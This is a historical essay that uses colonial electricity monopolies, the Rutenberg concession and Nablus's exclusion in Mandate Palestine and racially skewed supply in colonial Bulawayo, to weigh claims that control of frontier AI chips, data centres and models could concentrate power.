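# Colonial Electricity Grids and the Control of Frontier AI Infrastructure

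## The claim, and how grids and AI infrastructure work

The Palestinian town of Nablus stayed off the electricity grid throughout the British Mandate in Palestine, which ended in 1948. In 1921 the British had granted Pinhas Rutenberg, a Zionist engineer, a concession, which is a right that a government gives a private party to build and run a service in a territory on stated terms. It barred almost anyone else from generating electricity for sale. Many people in Nablus would not buy from Rutenberg's company because it supported a Jewish state, and the company turned down a joint venture that town leaders proposed to save face. Nobody else could legally step in, so the town went without a proper public supply, as the historian Fredrik Meiton recounts in *Nation or Industry* (Jerusalem Quarterly, 2019).

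Nablus is part of a larger history. From the late nineteenth century onwards, companies, town councils and colonial governments across the British Empire built electricity systems that served settlers, officials, industry and local elites long before most of the population. Historians have documented this in colonial Zimbabwe and British India as well as in Palestine. Some writers on artificial intelligence now fear that the chips, data centres and models behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given date, put comparable power in few hands. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes the concentration of power through AI infrastructure as nearly impossible to reverse once it is in place.

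### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for reading the colonial grids as a warning about AI goes like this.

1. Those who controlled colonial grids decided who was served, and they favoured their own group.
2. This added to the group's dominance and did not merely reflect it.
3. Control of frontier AI infrastructure is similar in the respects that mattered.

The conclusion is that control of frontier AI infrastructure could concentrate power, by letting a small group decide for others without effective checks, and could exclude whole populations.

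The pattern of wiring alone cannot prove favouritism, because a company that wired only the most profitable streets would leave out most poor people whoever they were. Better evidence comes from suppliers who turned away or discouraged people for reasons other than money. *Connecting the Empire* (2017), a review of research on colonial infrastructure by Jonas van der Straeten and Ute Hasenöhrl, cites Moses Chikowero's study of Bulawayo, in what is now Zimbabwe, where the municipality promoted electricity to European households and discouraged Africans from using it. The case of Nablus is less clear, because the refusals there came from both sides, and by the mid-1930s most of the larger Arab towns had signed up with Rutenberg's company.

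The claim that grids added to dominance is harder to prove, because power lines everywhere are built where the money is. A historian has to show that the favoured group got something through the grid that it would otherwise have lacked. Meiton tries to do this with the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, the growing resistance of a large technical system to changes of course. In Meiton's account, cheap power encouraged Jewish farms to irrigate, and demand from their pumps helped the grid to grow. Arab farms, which were mostly off the grid, had no part in this cycle. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl criticise the older habit, which they trace to Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), of treating infrastructure as an instrument that simply did what the colonisers wanted. They prefer studies that show bargaining, resistance and unintended results.

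The analogy with AI depends on whatever allowed the people in charge of a grid to exclude others and gain by it, rather than on poles and cables. That was probably the lack of another supplier and the importance of the service to making a living, though this is debatable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues in general terms that concentrated AI infrastructure limits who can take part in frontier development and leaves everyone else as adopters, clients or rule-takers. But being a client is not the same as being excluded, so the argument needs a reason to think that clients could become excluded.

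### How a grid works

Power stations turn the energy of coal, oil or falling water into electricity. Transmission lines carry it in bulk at high voltage to substations, and distribution lines carry it from there at low voltage along streets and into buildings. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires, which rises with the square of the current. Ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, so the loss falls to a hundredth. This allows a station on a river to supply a city many miles away.

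Electricity is hard to store, so at every moment the supplier has to generate roughly what customers are using at that moment. Engineers call this demand the load. The system must be large enough for the highest load of the year, and its owner pays for the machines and lines whether anybody uses them or not. The cost of one unit (a kilowatt-hour) is then, roughly:

cost per unit = F / (8,760 × P × L) + c

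Here F is the yearly fixed cost, P the peak load in kilowatts, L the load factor (the average load as a share of the peak), 8,760 the number of hours in a year, and c the fuel burned for each unit. In an invented system with a peak of 1,000 kilowatts and fixed costs of £20,000 a year, the fixed cost per unit is about 1.1 pence at a load factor of 20 per cent and less than 0.4 pence at 60 per cent. Lamps alone give a low load factor because people use them for only a few hours in the evening. Mills and irrigation pumps raise it by using electricity during the day. Large generators also cost less per kilowatt than small ones and waste less fuel, so suppliers seek large and steady customers.

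Rutenberg's firm, the Palestine Electric Corporation, shows the effect on price. According to the sales and revenue figures in Meiton's article, it sold 2.3 million units in 1926 for an average of about 28 mils each (a mil was a thousandth of a Palestine pound). In 1935 it sold 50 million at just under 10 mils. Some of that fall must come from a change in customers, since irrigation had gone from nothing to about a third of sales and bulk users normally pay less than households. But bulk users also make a large system cheap to run, so it is hard to separate the effect of the change in customers from that of lower running costs.

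The same arithmetic works against a place with little demand. The corporation's standard contract with a town required a minimum level of consumption, to justify the expense of the high-voltage line and the transformer station. A poor town could fall short of that minimum without any ill will on the company's part. It could still have had some electricity from small generators. Meiton observes that electricity usually arrives in a country this way, with scattered generators that run some lamps or a water pump, and that large systems come later, when there is enough demand to make connecting them worthwhile. Palestine's large system was built before that demand existed.

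If two electricity companies ran parallel wires down the same street, each would have to spread a full set of fixed costs over half the customers, and sooner or later one would buy or ruin the other. Investors also want some security before they pay for equipment that they cannot move. For these reasons, governments have often granted one company a concession with an exclusivity clause, which forbids anyone else to provide the service. In exchange, they may control its prices or impose a universal service obligation, a legal duty to serve everyone in the area on reasonable terms. The economic case for a monopoly applies only where wires already run, but in Palestine the exclusivity clause also forbade anyone else to supply power from a diesel generator in a town that the monopolist had never reached.

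### The layers of AI infrastructure

Specialised chips and the data centres that house them provide compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background paper for competition regulators, describes how these chips are supplied. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no factories and sends its designs to manufacturers, mainly the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has become the standard way to program the chips, so a customer who switches supplier may have to rewrite a lot of code. A new generation of chips appears every year or two and can soon make the last one obsolete, while grid equipment is replaced much more slowly.

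Data centres wire the chips together, cool them and supply them with electricity. Large sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses about three times as much electricity in a year as the Palestine Electric Corporation sold in 1947. Some operators build data centres for their own use, and cloud providers rent time on theirs to developers.

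Developers use this infrastructure to train models and to run them. During training, a program runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, to improve its predictions. Training is long and concentrated. Afterwards the developer, or someone else with the weights, runs the finished model around the clock to answer requests from as many users as the available chips can serve.

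A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A developer who publishes the file for download, making the model open-weight, cannot recall the copies. The makers of the leading models mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. A user's request travels to a data centre, the provider's software checks the account and counts the tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads and writes), and the answer comes back. Because each request passes through this software, the provider can charge more, slow the service down or refuse it.

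AI infrastructure, like electricity, has high fixed costs and economies of scale. A Bank for International Settlements study, *AI supply chain* (2025), finds that these are among the forces shaping the five layers of the supply chain, which are hardware, cloud services, training data, models and applications. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, but each answer also uses chip time, so serving another user always costs something. Concentration differs between layers. The OECD finds that chips and cloud services are the bottlenecks, while developers of language models have repeatedly overtaken one another and prices have fallen.

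### Owning, using and cutting off

People arguing about infrastructure often confuse who owns it, who can use it, and who can cut others off. Access is the ability to use a service, with or without any say over it. Control is the power to decide who gets the service, on what terms, and who loses it.

The later history of Nablus shows the difference between access to electricity and control over it. After 1948, under Jordanian rule, the town had its own municipal electricity company, according to MERIP's *Power Struggles* (2025), an article on energy in Palestinian politics. By 2015, thousands of homes had the access that Nablus lacked under the Mandate, but the town depended on power from Israel's state electric company. That February, the company reduced the supply to Nablus and Jenin for 45 minutes. It said it was owed about $500 million, while Palestinian officials acknowledged owing no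 more than $12.5 million, according to JTA's *Israel briefly cuts Nablus, Jenin electricity* (2015).

Ownership is the usual route to control, but a government can also direct a company in which it owns no shares. Legal authority doesn't guarantee control either. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl cite Ronen Shamir's finding that although the British had legal authority in Palestine, the electrification scheme ended up in the hands of a German contractor, against their original intentions, because the electric company had the local engineering knowledge and the British did not.

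AI allows more combinations of access and control. Someone with a chatbot account has only access. A start-up may own its model's weights but rent all the chips that run it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model onto their own machine can't be cut off from that version, but has no claim on the next one. Suppliers can also exert pressure without cutting customers off. At an OECD meeting on AI infrastructure in December 2025, competition officials and experts raised concerns about restricted or delayed access to critical inputs, and about contracts and technical choices that make it costly to leave a supplier.

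### Who has made the comparison

People often compare AI with electricity, usually to make a point about productivity. *AI and the Economy* (2026), for example, notes that the greatest gains from electrification came in the industries that used the power, not the one that sold it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the comparison to describe a business. In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference in Washington that intelligence would become a utility that people "buy from us on a meter", according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026). Metering is only part of what makes a service a utility. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that American AI companies buy electricity at prices shaped by a century of public regulation but sell their tokens at whatever price the market will bear.

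Writers on AI governance have also drawn lessons from early electrification, but mainly in the United States and Britain. They have looked at how fatal accidents with overhead wires in New York led to regulation, how insurers shaped the first safety codes, and why Britain in 1926 gave a public board the job of building a national grid. These cases are useful for understanding safety and coordination, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a population is left out, because nearly everyone in both countries eventually got electricity.

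Writers who compare AI with colonialism mostly focus on things other than electricity grids. The best-known academic version, *Decolonial AI* by Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), borrows the notion of coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast formal colonial rule. It describes technology companies as metropoles, or centres of power, with consumers and civil society on the periphery. It identifies five "sites" where colonial patterns reappear: algorithmic decision systems, low-paid data labelling, the testing of products on people with weak legal protection, national AI policies, and development projects. The paper discusses ownership of data infrastructure under national policy, but electricity grids are not among the sites. It also warns that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to crude binaries. The same caution applies to labelling people "settlers"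 and "natives" on a map of a grid. Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) uses the term "AI colonialism" for forms of domination and oppression, characteristic of colonial rule, that AI development continues or worsens. The journalist Karen Hao brought such views to a wider public in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022).

*The grid inside the grid* (Africa Is Country, 2026), an essay on new AI data centres in South Africa and Kenya, is probably the closest anyone has come to connecting grids and AI. In South Africa, data-centre operators are contracting for private solar power and moving it over the public network, which still needs expansion. The essay warns of enclaves with reliable electricity inside a public system that is struggling to grow. These enclaves resemble colonial towns, but the essay treats the data centre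 as the grid's privileged customer, whereas the argument about frontier AI treats it as the power station and is about whom its owner will serve.

No published work appears to compare the electricity histories of Palestine, Zimbabwe and India with the control of chips, data centres and models. This report has to assemble the comparison from separate histories, which were written to answer questions about empire, race and nation, not to test a claim about AI.

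## Exclusive concession: the electricity monopoly in Mandate Palestine

The electricity monopoly in Palestine left an unusually full legal record because Euripide Mavrommatis, a Greek subject with an older contract to light Jerusalem, challenged the monopoly. Greece took his case to an international court, whose judges set out the terms of Rutenberg's monopoly contract at length.

Rutenberg's exclusive concession gave him the right to supply electricity and a government promise to license nobody else. Because of that promise, competitors could not undercut him, and any town that could not agree terms with him had no other lawful source of public supply.

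### The terms of the concession

Britain made two agreements with Rutenberg in September 1921. On the 12th it gave him a concession to use the Auja, a small river near Jaffa, for electricity and irrigation. The agreement of the 21st was in effect an option on the Jordan and its tributary the Yarmuk. If Rutenberg met certain conditions within two years, the High Commissioner, who headed the British government in Palestine, had to grant him the concession. In the meantime the High Commissioner could not give anyone else a licence that conflicted with it. Rutenberg did not receive this main concession until 5 March 1926, and by then the agreement had kept competitors out for more than four years.

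In January 1914, under Ottoman rule, the city of Jerusalem gave Mavrommatis a concession for electric power and tramways within twenty kilometres of the city. The war stopped the work. In April 1921 he wrote to the new British administration to revive the concession, and officials advised him to reach an agreement with Rutenberg. Rutenberg thought this premature until the authorities had recognised the older concession. On the same condition, a Paris bank had been ready to reopen talks on financing Mavrommatis. That December it withdrew because of the grant to Rutenberg, according to the 1925 judgment in *The Mavrommatis Jerusalem Concessions* by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court.

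Clause 29 of the draft concession helps explain the bank's caution. If an older concession overlapped with Rutenberg's, his company could ask the High Commissioner in writing to annul it. The company would have to cover the owner's compensation, but it could then raise its charges by a corresponding amount, so its customers would have paid for the removal of a competitor.

The Court held that Mavrommatis's Jerusalem rights were valid and that clause 29 was incompatible with them. Britain gave him new contracts in February 1926, and Rutenberg's final concession was signed eight days later. When the dispute came back, the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) noted that Rutenberg's concession expressly reserved the older Jerusalem rights. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Electric Concession Goes to London Concern* (1928) that Mavrommatis then sold out to a London company,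 which expected to light the city within fifteen months. Jerusalem stayed outside the monopoly because Mavrommatis had held a contract older than the British administration and a foreign government was willing to sue over it, while towns with neither had no comparable remedy.

In 1927 the Palestine government published an ordinance setting out the company's rights and duties. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the exclusive rights ran for 70 years. The company could ask the government to expropriate land, buildings and existing electricity businesses, with compensation. In return it had to build dams, a power house on the Jordan and lines to supply the districts of Jaffa, Haifa, Tiberias and Ramleh within five years, or pay £2,000 for each month of delay. The ban on other suppliers covered almost the whole country, but the building duties the agency listed covered only part of it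 and did not include Nablus. A universal service obligation would have required the company to supply the remaining areas too.

Control of the company was more mixed than its ownership. The concession described it as a public utility body "under Government control", and the government could supervise its finances. The High Commissioner had to approve its statutes in agreement with the Zionist Organisation, which the Mandate recognised as the Jewish agency advising on the Jewish national home. In *The Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* (1924), the Permanent Court of International Justice treated the concession as a form of public control over the country's resources. The Mandate allowed the administration to arrange public works with the Jewish agency but made no such provision for the Arab majority, as *Public Contracts during the Mandate*, on the Palestinian history site Palquest, notes.

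Britain could have set looser terms, as the authorities did east of the Jordan. The 1921 agreement covered Transjordan, but later amendments put the concession there under the Transjordan government's supervision and let Amman, Es Salt and Kerak get their electricity elsewhere, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Rutenberg Concession in Tranjordania Is Criticized*.

### From Jaffa to the national grid

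Rutenberg's first power house began to supply Jaffa and the neighbouring Jewish town of Tel Aviv on 28 June 1923. A minister told the House of Commons that 225 people or businesses had applied for connections by then and that the applications included "many from Arabs", but he gave no separate figure for Arabs (Hansard, 1923).

Rutenberg had obtained the Jaffa concession to use the water power of the Auja, but two years later a fuel-burning plant was still supplying the town. An MP told the Commons that local opinion wanted the river harnessed (Hansard, 1925). A peer had already complained in the House of Lords that Rutenberg's way of working differed considerably from what had won the concession (Hansard, 1924). These complaints fit Shamir's finding that the company's engineering knowledge let it steer the scheme away from Britain's original intentions.

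The larger project was a hydroelectric plant at Naharayim, where the Yarmuk meets the Jordan. By April 1928 the Palestine Electric Corporation had issued £657,951 in shares, and the British Treasury had agreed to guarantee a loan of £250,000, according to Hansard (1928). The concession required the company to finish by March 1931 unless it obtained an extension. Palquest dates the opening to 1930, but 1932 is the more common date, which would make the plant about a year late. By then the company was running four power stations, at Tel Aviv, Haifa, Tiberias and Naharayim, and its grid reached most of the Jewish towns and settlements on the coastal plain.

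Meiton gives the company's sales and, separately, consumption by use. The figures below are in millions of units.

| Year | Customers | Company's sales | Irrigation | Industry | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 6,550 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.4 | no figure |
| 1931 | 12,029 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1935 | 53,246 | 50.4 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 22.7 |
| 1939 | 85,526 | 84.1 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 1942 | 88,288 | 123.1 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 54.3 |
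| 1946 | 107,474 | 233.1 | 64.2 | 74.5 | 122.1 |

The figures for separate uses add up to more than the company's sales in most years, perhaps because they include electricity from other suppliers, such as the one in Jerusalem. Even so, from 1931 to 1946 pumps and factories, the steady daytime load, used more than half of the electricity.

Meiton interprets this growth as technological momentum, which by the early 1930s rested on heavy equipment and legal privileges. Immigration added to this momentum. The Jewish population rose from about 175,000 in 1931 to 474,000 in 1939, and the immigrants of those years brought an estimated fifty million Palestine pounds. They needed power, and the growing supply made it easier for the country to absorb more immigrants.

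It is difficult to say how much of this cycle the grid caused. Immigration on that scale, with that much capital, would have created industry under almost any electricity supplier. The grid probably contributed by lowering costs for people who could already invest, and very few Arab farmers could. Meiton borrows the economic historian Amos Nadan's explanation that Jewish farmers and firms had capital but paid high wages, so machines made sense for them, while labour was cheap and credit scarce in the Arab economy. An electric pump that paid for itself on a Jewish farm could therefore be a bad investment on an Arab farm a few miles away.

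### The Nablus negotiations

Nablus was a commercial town in the hills with a reputation as a stronghold of Palestinian nationalism. From the late 1920s some of its leading men repeatedly asked the Palestine Electric Corporation for a company owned jointly with the municipality, which would let the council buy electricity without dealing openly with Rutenberg. They said almost everyone in town privately wanted the grid. One of them asked the corporation not to reveal their names until the matter was settled.

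The corporation refused, saying it would make an agreement only "officially and openly" and would not bring electricity to a town against the population's wishes. It reasoned that the risk of sabotage was too great if the municipality could not defend a deal in public. This was a sensible commercial worry, since Arab opponents had attacked the company's equipment from the start. But the condition also meant that Nablus could have electricity only if its leaders publicly accepted a company that supported a Jewish state. The newspaper *al-Karmil* described the linemen and surveyors who visited the town as soldiers of that future state.

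Staying off the grid hurt Nablus more as the 1930s went on. Soap was the town's main industry, and new tariffs had closed its largest export market, Egypt. Syrian and Lebanese producers were competing for its second-largest, while new Jewish-owned factories in Haifa and Tel Aviv took customers at home. Nablus had a few generators, one of which powered a modest street-lighting system, but they were too small for industry.

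With most of the larger Arab towns already signed up, supporters of connecting Nablus to the grid went public. The mayor, Sulayman Tuqan, argued for it along with merchants, landowners and the chairman of the chamber of commerce, and they gathered many signatures on a petition. Tuqan was assaulted over the issue during a visit to a mosque. The quarrel also followed an existing political division between followers of the nationalist leader Hajj Amin al-Husayni and the opposition, to which Tuqan belonged. Nablus was therefore divided over the grid rather than united in a boycott, and the talks failed.

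The Arab Revolt against British rule and Zionism began with a general strike in April 1936. Rebels attacked the high-voltage lines along the coast, and the whole south of the country lost power twice that year. Each damaged pole cost the company about 75 Palestine pounds in repairs and lost income. After the revolt resumed in the autumn of 1937, repair crews travelled with armed guards, and the government let the company buy armoured cars and machine guns. Captain Orde Wingate, a British officer known for his counter-insurgency methods, trained company men to lay night ambushes beside the lines.

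The system held up partly because the company's engineers had learned from sabotage in the 1920s to lay lines densely around Arab areas, so that if rebels cut one route, current could take another. On the company's maps, the area between Tulkarm, Jenin and Nablus appeared as a blank space surrounded by dense power lines. The grid ran past these towns, and the company defended it against the residents, who received little or no electricity from it.

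Meiton argues that the revolt was probably a windfall for the company. Arabs had sold food worth 600,000 to 700,000 Palestine pounds a year to the Jewish population. When they stopped, Jewish farms took over much of this trade, and their pumps used more power. Consumption for irrigation rose from about 16 million units in 1935 to 28.5 million in 1939. Meiton's own figures leave room for doubt, because two-thirds of that increase came in 1936 alone and consumption barely changed over the next two years. The revolt may have deepened the separation between the Arab and Jewish economies, as Meiton says, but growth in the company's total sales fell from 46 per cent in 1935 to about 9 per cent in 1937 and 1 per cent in 1938. About 5,000 Palestinians were killed in the revolt and 10,000 wounded.

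In January 1940 the assistant district commissioner in Nablus, a British official, asked the corporation to connect the town. A group calling itself the Arab Association of Nablus warned Rutenberg that it would be safer to stay away. The company was already reluctant to build extensions in wartime, and Rutenberg considered Nablus a "peculiar case" that was best avoided. The company did not grant the official's request, which shows how little the phrase "under Government control" meant in practice.

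In January 1945 Nablus made a more modest request, proposing a joint company owned 51 per cent by the municipality and 49 per cent by the corporation. The new company would install a small diesel generator, separate from the grid, to run the water supply, some street lights and a few houses. The town's representatives hoped that this would gradually accustom nationalists to the corporation, until it could take over the works fully. The corporation rejected the plan by telephone a week later. In February a local engineer, Dawud 'Arafat, made a technical case for it. He said that Nablus could not use enough power to reach the minimum in the standard contract, so a high-voltage line from Tulkarm would not pay until the local economy had grown. The corporation's secretary noted that 'Arafat was "clearly very smart", but the corporation turned the proposal down again.

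This refusal did more harm than the earlier ones. In the 1930s the question was whether Nablus would join the grid, which many people in the town opposed. In 1945 the town offered the monopolist almost half of a small local supply that would not have used the company's lines. Without the exclusivity clause, the council could have bought the generator anyway.

By the autumn of 1947 the two sides had agreed that Nablus would borrow 60,000 Palestine pounds from the British administration and lend the money to the company to pay for the connection, because the town could not guarantee the minimum consumption. The sum was less than nine days' revenue for the company that year. According to Meiton, the company had often put future plans ahead of actual demand when it extended supply elsewhere. If so, it relaxed its commercial rule for others and enforced it against Nablus, which looks more like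 discrimination than anything else in the negotiations does. The parties signed the supply agreement on 10 February 1948, when Jews and Arabs were already fighting, and the company never built the connection.

The war left Nablus under Jordanian rule, beyond the reach of the concession, and the city built its own electricity system in the 1950s. After Israel captured the West Bank in June 1967, the mayor promptly sued the company's successor to recover the 60,000 pounds, with 9 per cent interest.

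### Boycott or exclusion?

British ministers defended the grant on practical grounds. Edward Wood, speaking for the Colonial Office in November 1921, told the Commons that nobody else had applied for such a concession and that apparently nobody else could have carried it out. He also expected Rutenberg to employ Palestinians in large numbers, according to Hansard (1921). His claim about applicants was true only in the narrow sense that apparently nobody else had applied to supply the whole country, the scale on which the government had chosen to offer the work. Others had wanted to supply particular towns. Mavrommatis had written to the Palestine government about his Jerusalem concession nearly seven months before Wood spoke. Hansard's *Concession Palestine* records that an MP also asked Winston Churchill, then Colonial Secretary, about an earlier application that seems to have been for electric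 light in Bethlehem, and that Churchill replied that London had no information about it.

The argument about capital is stronger. Rutenberg raised more than half a million pounds and built a system that worked, at a time when the Arab economy was attracting almost no new capital. The company also supplied Arab customers, and a town willing to sign openly could usually get connected. On this view, Nablus was not connected because much of its population did not want to be, and the company respected that preference.

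Arabs objected that this choice was hardly fair. In the Lords in 1922, Lord Islington said that the concession would give a Jewish citizen wide powers over the Arabs. According to The Spectator (1922), Lord Balfour, who as foreign secretary had promised British support for a Jewish national home, called such fears "fantastic" and said that the world would watch every act of the Palestine government. Arabs complained repeatedly about the monopoly, but according to Palquest, the British dismissed the complaints, saying that only European Jews could modernise the country. Palquest quotes Churchill, who defended the concession by saying that the Arabs "would not in a thousand years have taken effective steps" to irrigate and electrify Palestine.

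A boycott normally has drawbacks for buyers but leaves them other sellers. Here the British had made sure that there were none. The Arab case on Nablus is convincing. The company had good reason to fear sabotage, and opponents in the town did threaten to kill its workers, but neither fact explains why the law had to stop the town from running its own diesel generator. The exemptions in Transjordan show that the government could have lifted that ban without taking any customers from the company. What Nablus did in the 1950s is further evidence, but it is imperfect because diesel plant and local demand may both have changed by then.

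The clause is a much weaker explanation for the nationwide gap. By the end of the 1930s Jews were using over 90 per cent of the electricity, even though most of the larger Arab towns had been able to buy it for several years. In 1942 consumption per head was about 232 units among Jews and 11.5 among Arabs. Most of that difference must come from what people could afford to do with electricity, including running pumps and factories, which Arab owners could rarely finance. Shamir (2013), however, argues in *Current Flow*, a study of the 1920s, that building a grid creates social differences and kinds of consumer rather than simply following existing ones. The irrigation figures offer some support for this, since cheap power for pumps made one kind of farming more profitable than another, but they cannot show how far the two economies would have diverged without it.

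### The grid and the border

The electricity network also influenced proposals to partition Palestine. In 1937 a British commission proposed dividing the territory into Jewish and Arab states. A second commission, which worked on the details, noted that the company sold only a small part of its power in the proposed Arab state, and recommended moving the border so that the Jordan power station and other vital points fell on the Jewish side. According to Meiton, every later proposal also placed the power station and the high-voltage lines on the Jewish side, including the Morrison–Grady plan of 1946, which gave the Jewish area only 17 per cent of the land.

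None of these plans took effect. Armies and armistice talks settled the borders in 1949, but the whole transmission network ended up inside Israel. The line from the Jordan power house to Tel Aviv, built more than a decade earlier, closely follows the boundary with the West Bank. Meiton thinks this is hardly a coincidence. He is probably right, but the grid need not have caused the border to fall there. The company built its lines to reach Jewish customers and skirted the Arab hill towns, and in 1948 Jewish forces were strongest where Jews lived. The pattern of settlement could therefore have produced both the route of the line and the position of the troops.

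The partition plans are better evidence that the grid added to Zionist power, because the planners gave their reasons. Arab consumption was low partly because of poverty and partly because of the concession and the opposition it provoked. The commission then used that low consumption as a reason to put the power system in the Jewish state.

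## Exclusion by race: electricity in colonial Zimbabwe

A supplier excludes people by race when it refuses or discourages them as customers because of their race, regardless of what they can pay. Because colonial rule also kept most Africans poor, the most revealing cases are people who had money but still went without electricity, and suppliers who sought customers from one group while discouraging another.

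In Bulawayo, the second city of Southern Rhodesia (the British colony that is now Zimbabwe), the town council favoured the settlers. It answered to the ratepayers, the property owners who paid local taxes, all of whom were white. The exclusion there did not depend on a private monopolist like Rutenberg.

### Customers the council did not want

Moses Chikowero's *Subalternating Currents* (2007), the main study of the city's electricity, covers the years 1894 to 1939, beginning soon after the British South Africa Company conquered the Ndebele kingdom. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl draw on it to describe a municipality that ran special programmes to win over European households while it put Africans off.

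Electricity suppliers normally want every paying customer their wires can reach, and Hughes built his account of how electricity systems grow around people who looked for new demand. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl cite Bulawayo as evidence that the pattern can differ outside the West, because a supplier there deliberately passed over possible customers on racial grounds.

Cost, rather than race, might explain some of the exclusion. A household that burns one lamp for a few hours may never repay the cost of its meter and service wire, and African wages were very low. Donald Macintyre, a baker who dominated the council for some twenty years, told a government commission in 1943 that he fed his African workers and paid them 30 to 35 shillings a month, or about £20 a year. Few of them could have bought much electricity. The review gives no tariffs or numbers of connections, so it cannot show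 how many Africans price alone would have kept out.

Price alone cannot explain the exclusion. Some Africans in Bulawayo made a living without working for wages. Thornton's *The struggle for profit and participation by an emerging African petty bourgeoisie* follows them from 1893 to 1933 and finds that their demands for a fuller part in the colonial economy came to look like a challenge to the system. Distance was not always the obstacle either. In the early 1900s the town had five to six thousand Europeans, and about as many black servants and employees lived inside its boundaries, mostly in wretched compounds, according to The Herald's *How men and women lived in colonial Bulawayo*.

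Higher pay did not necessarily get Africans electric light. One example comes from elsewhere in the region, probably Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia). In 1958 a writer in the magazine Africa South observed that an African broadcaster earning £600 a year was likely to live next to a messenger earning £60, and that neither had electric light. Both used communal water and washing facilities. Employers had to house their African staff, and most of the housing was of the same poor standard. Only the mines and sometimes the education department offered graduates anything better.

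### Housing as the gate

The broadcaster's difficulty was his house, and housing was probably the most effective barrier in Bulawayo too. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl explain that colonial administrators drew up zones with different building regulations, and that these largely determined in advance who could connect to a network, because connection depended on property rights, secure tenure and building standards. Suppliers want buildings that are safe to wire and customers who will stay and pay their bills, and occupants need the right to install wiring. Building and tenure rules can therefore keep a whole population off the grid without mentioning electricity.

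Terence Ranger's *City Versus State in Zimbabwe* (2007), a history of Bulawayo's quarrels with central government, describes the city council's harsh regulations for its African "location", the segregated settlement later known as Makokoba. The council drew them up in 1895, before the government had any, and still used them in the 1940s. The location lay on common land outside the township, and the council regarded it as council property. African residents had built many of its houses themselves, but in the late 1920s and 1930s the council acquired and demolished these and built rows of brick cottages, which it let to tenants. After that, the council decided as landlord whether to wire a house, while also promoting electricity to Europeans. Ranger writes about housing and local government, not electricity, so this last point is an inference from his account and the history of electricity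 taken together.

The tenants objected. Masotsha Ndlovu, an organiser of the Industrial and Commercial Workers Union who lived in the location, told a meeting in July 1929 that a white man who paid rent had a house nobody could enter without his permission, while the council's police raided Africans in theirs. "We are kept here to pay money to the Council," he said. Residents asked for a hospital, a government school, a recreation hall, better sanitation and compensation for the demolished houses.

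Electricity does not appear among these demands. Perhaps people who lacked decent drains had more urgent things to ask for, or perhaps they did not expect to get electricity. Its absence weakens the idea that people were clamouring for the grid in 1929, and is a reason not to assume that they shared the expectations of later periods.

Residents pressed for the right to build. In March 1930 about 350 people met a commission of inquiry sent by the prime minister, Howard Moffat, and Ndlovu asked that Africans again be free to build houses as good as they could afford. The commissioners agreed, reporting that the location had developed as if it were "the private estate of the ratepayers", and recommended letting Africans build to plans approved by the council. The council replied that Africans only put up "unsightly and insanitary premises". A 1931 law gave the government power to intervene,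 but the depression had weakened Moffat and the government did not use it. Africans with savings had lost their best chance of owning a house they could wire at their own expense.

Councils also funded public building along racial lines. They borrowed against the town's rateable property, which belonged to whites. In 1937 Macintyre, then mayor, explained that some councillors did not want to use up this borrowing power on "native buildings" when other municipal services needed it. The council preferred to pay for African housing from the profits of its beer hall, where Africans drank. Godfrey Huggins, who became prime minister in 1933, later told parliament that he had once asked Macintyre, as a Bulawayo councillor, when the council would replace its filthy houses, and that Macintyre had replied, "When the natives drink more beer".

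Not all of the beer money went to housing either. In 1930 the council denied that it had a duty to spend the whole surplus on Africans, arguing that they should help pay for the whole town's essential services. Africans were therefore contributing to a municipal budget they had no vote on. Ranger does not say whether any of the money was spent on the electricity supply. If it was, drinkers in the location were subsidising electricity that the council discouraged them from using.

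Macintyre told the 1943 commission that the best African workers came to town for twelve months and then went home to their wives and cattle, while other men took their place. A council that believed this had no reason to plan for African households and little reason to sell electricity to men who would leave within a year. But the council had helped create the shortage of settled families by providing little family housing, and it then treated that shortage as a fact about Africans.

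### Lighting as policing

Africans in Bulawayo did get some electric lighting. Chikowero found that the authorities installed it to control unauthorised movement after dark, and van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl cite this as a very direct use of electricity to discipline colonial subjects. Africans in the colony's towns had to carry passes, and the lighting made it harder for people without them to slip past patrols at night.

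The location already had council patrols, which the 1930 commissioners described as "'police' who are not police at all". Ndlovu's complaints in 1929 were largely about raids, in which he said women had the blankets pulled off them. Residents would not have welcomed lamps put up to help these patrols.

Street lighting is useful to the people who walk under it. Nablus had a modest system and wanted more, and a lamp in Bulawayo may have made the way home safer for a woman coming back late from work, whatever the council's motive for installing it. The two towns differed in who decided where the lamps went and why. In Nablus, the town council was lighting its own streets. The people of Makokoba, in Bulawayo, had access to light but no control over it. They had asked for an elected advisory board in 1930, and the council had refused on the grounds that agitators might take it over.

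A supplier can therefore use the same electricity connection to serve a population and to dominate it. The number of connections would not show the domination, because each lamp in the location would count as an improvement in supply.

### Better houses, weaker wires

The council's 1939 policy changed a good deal after the war, which complicates the case. Huggins had come to accept that Africans would live in the towns permanently, and in 1946 he got parliament to pass an act that required councils to house them and employers to pay their rent.

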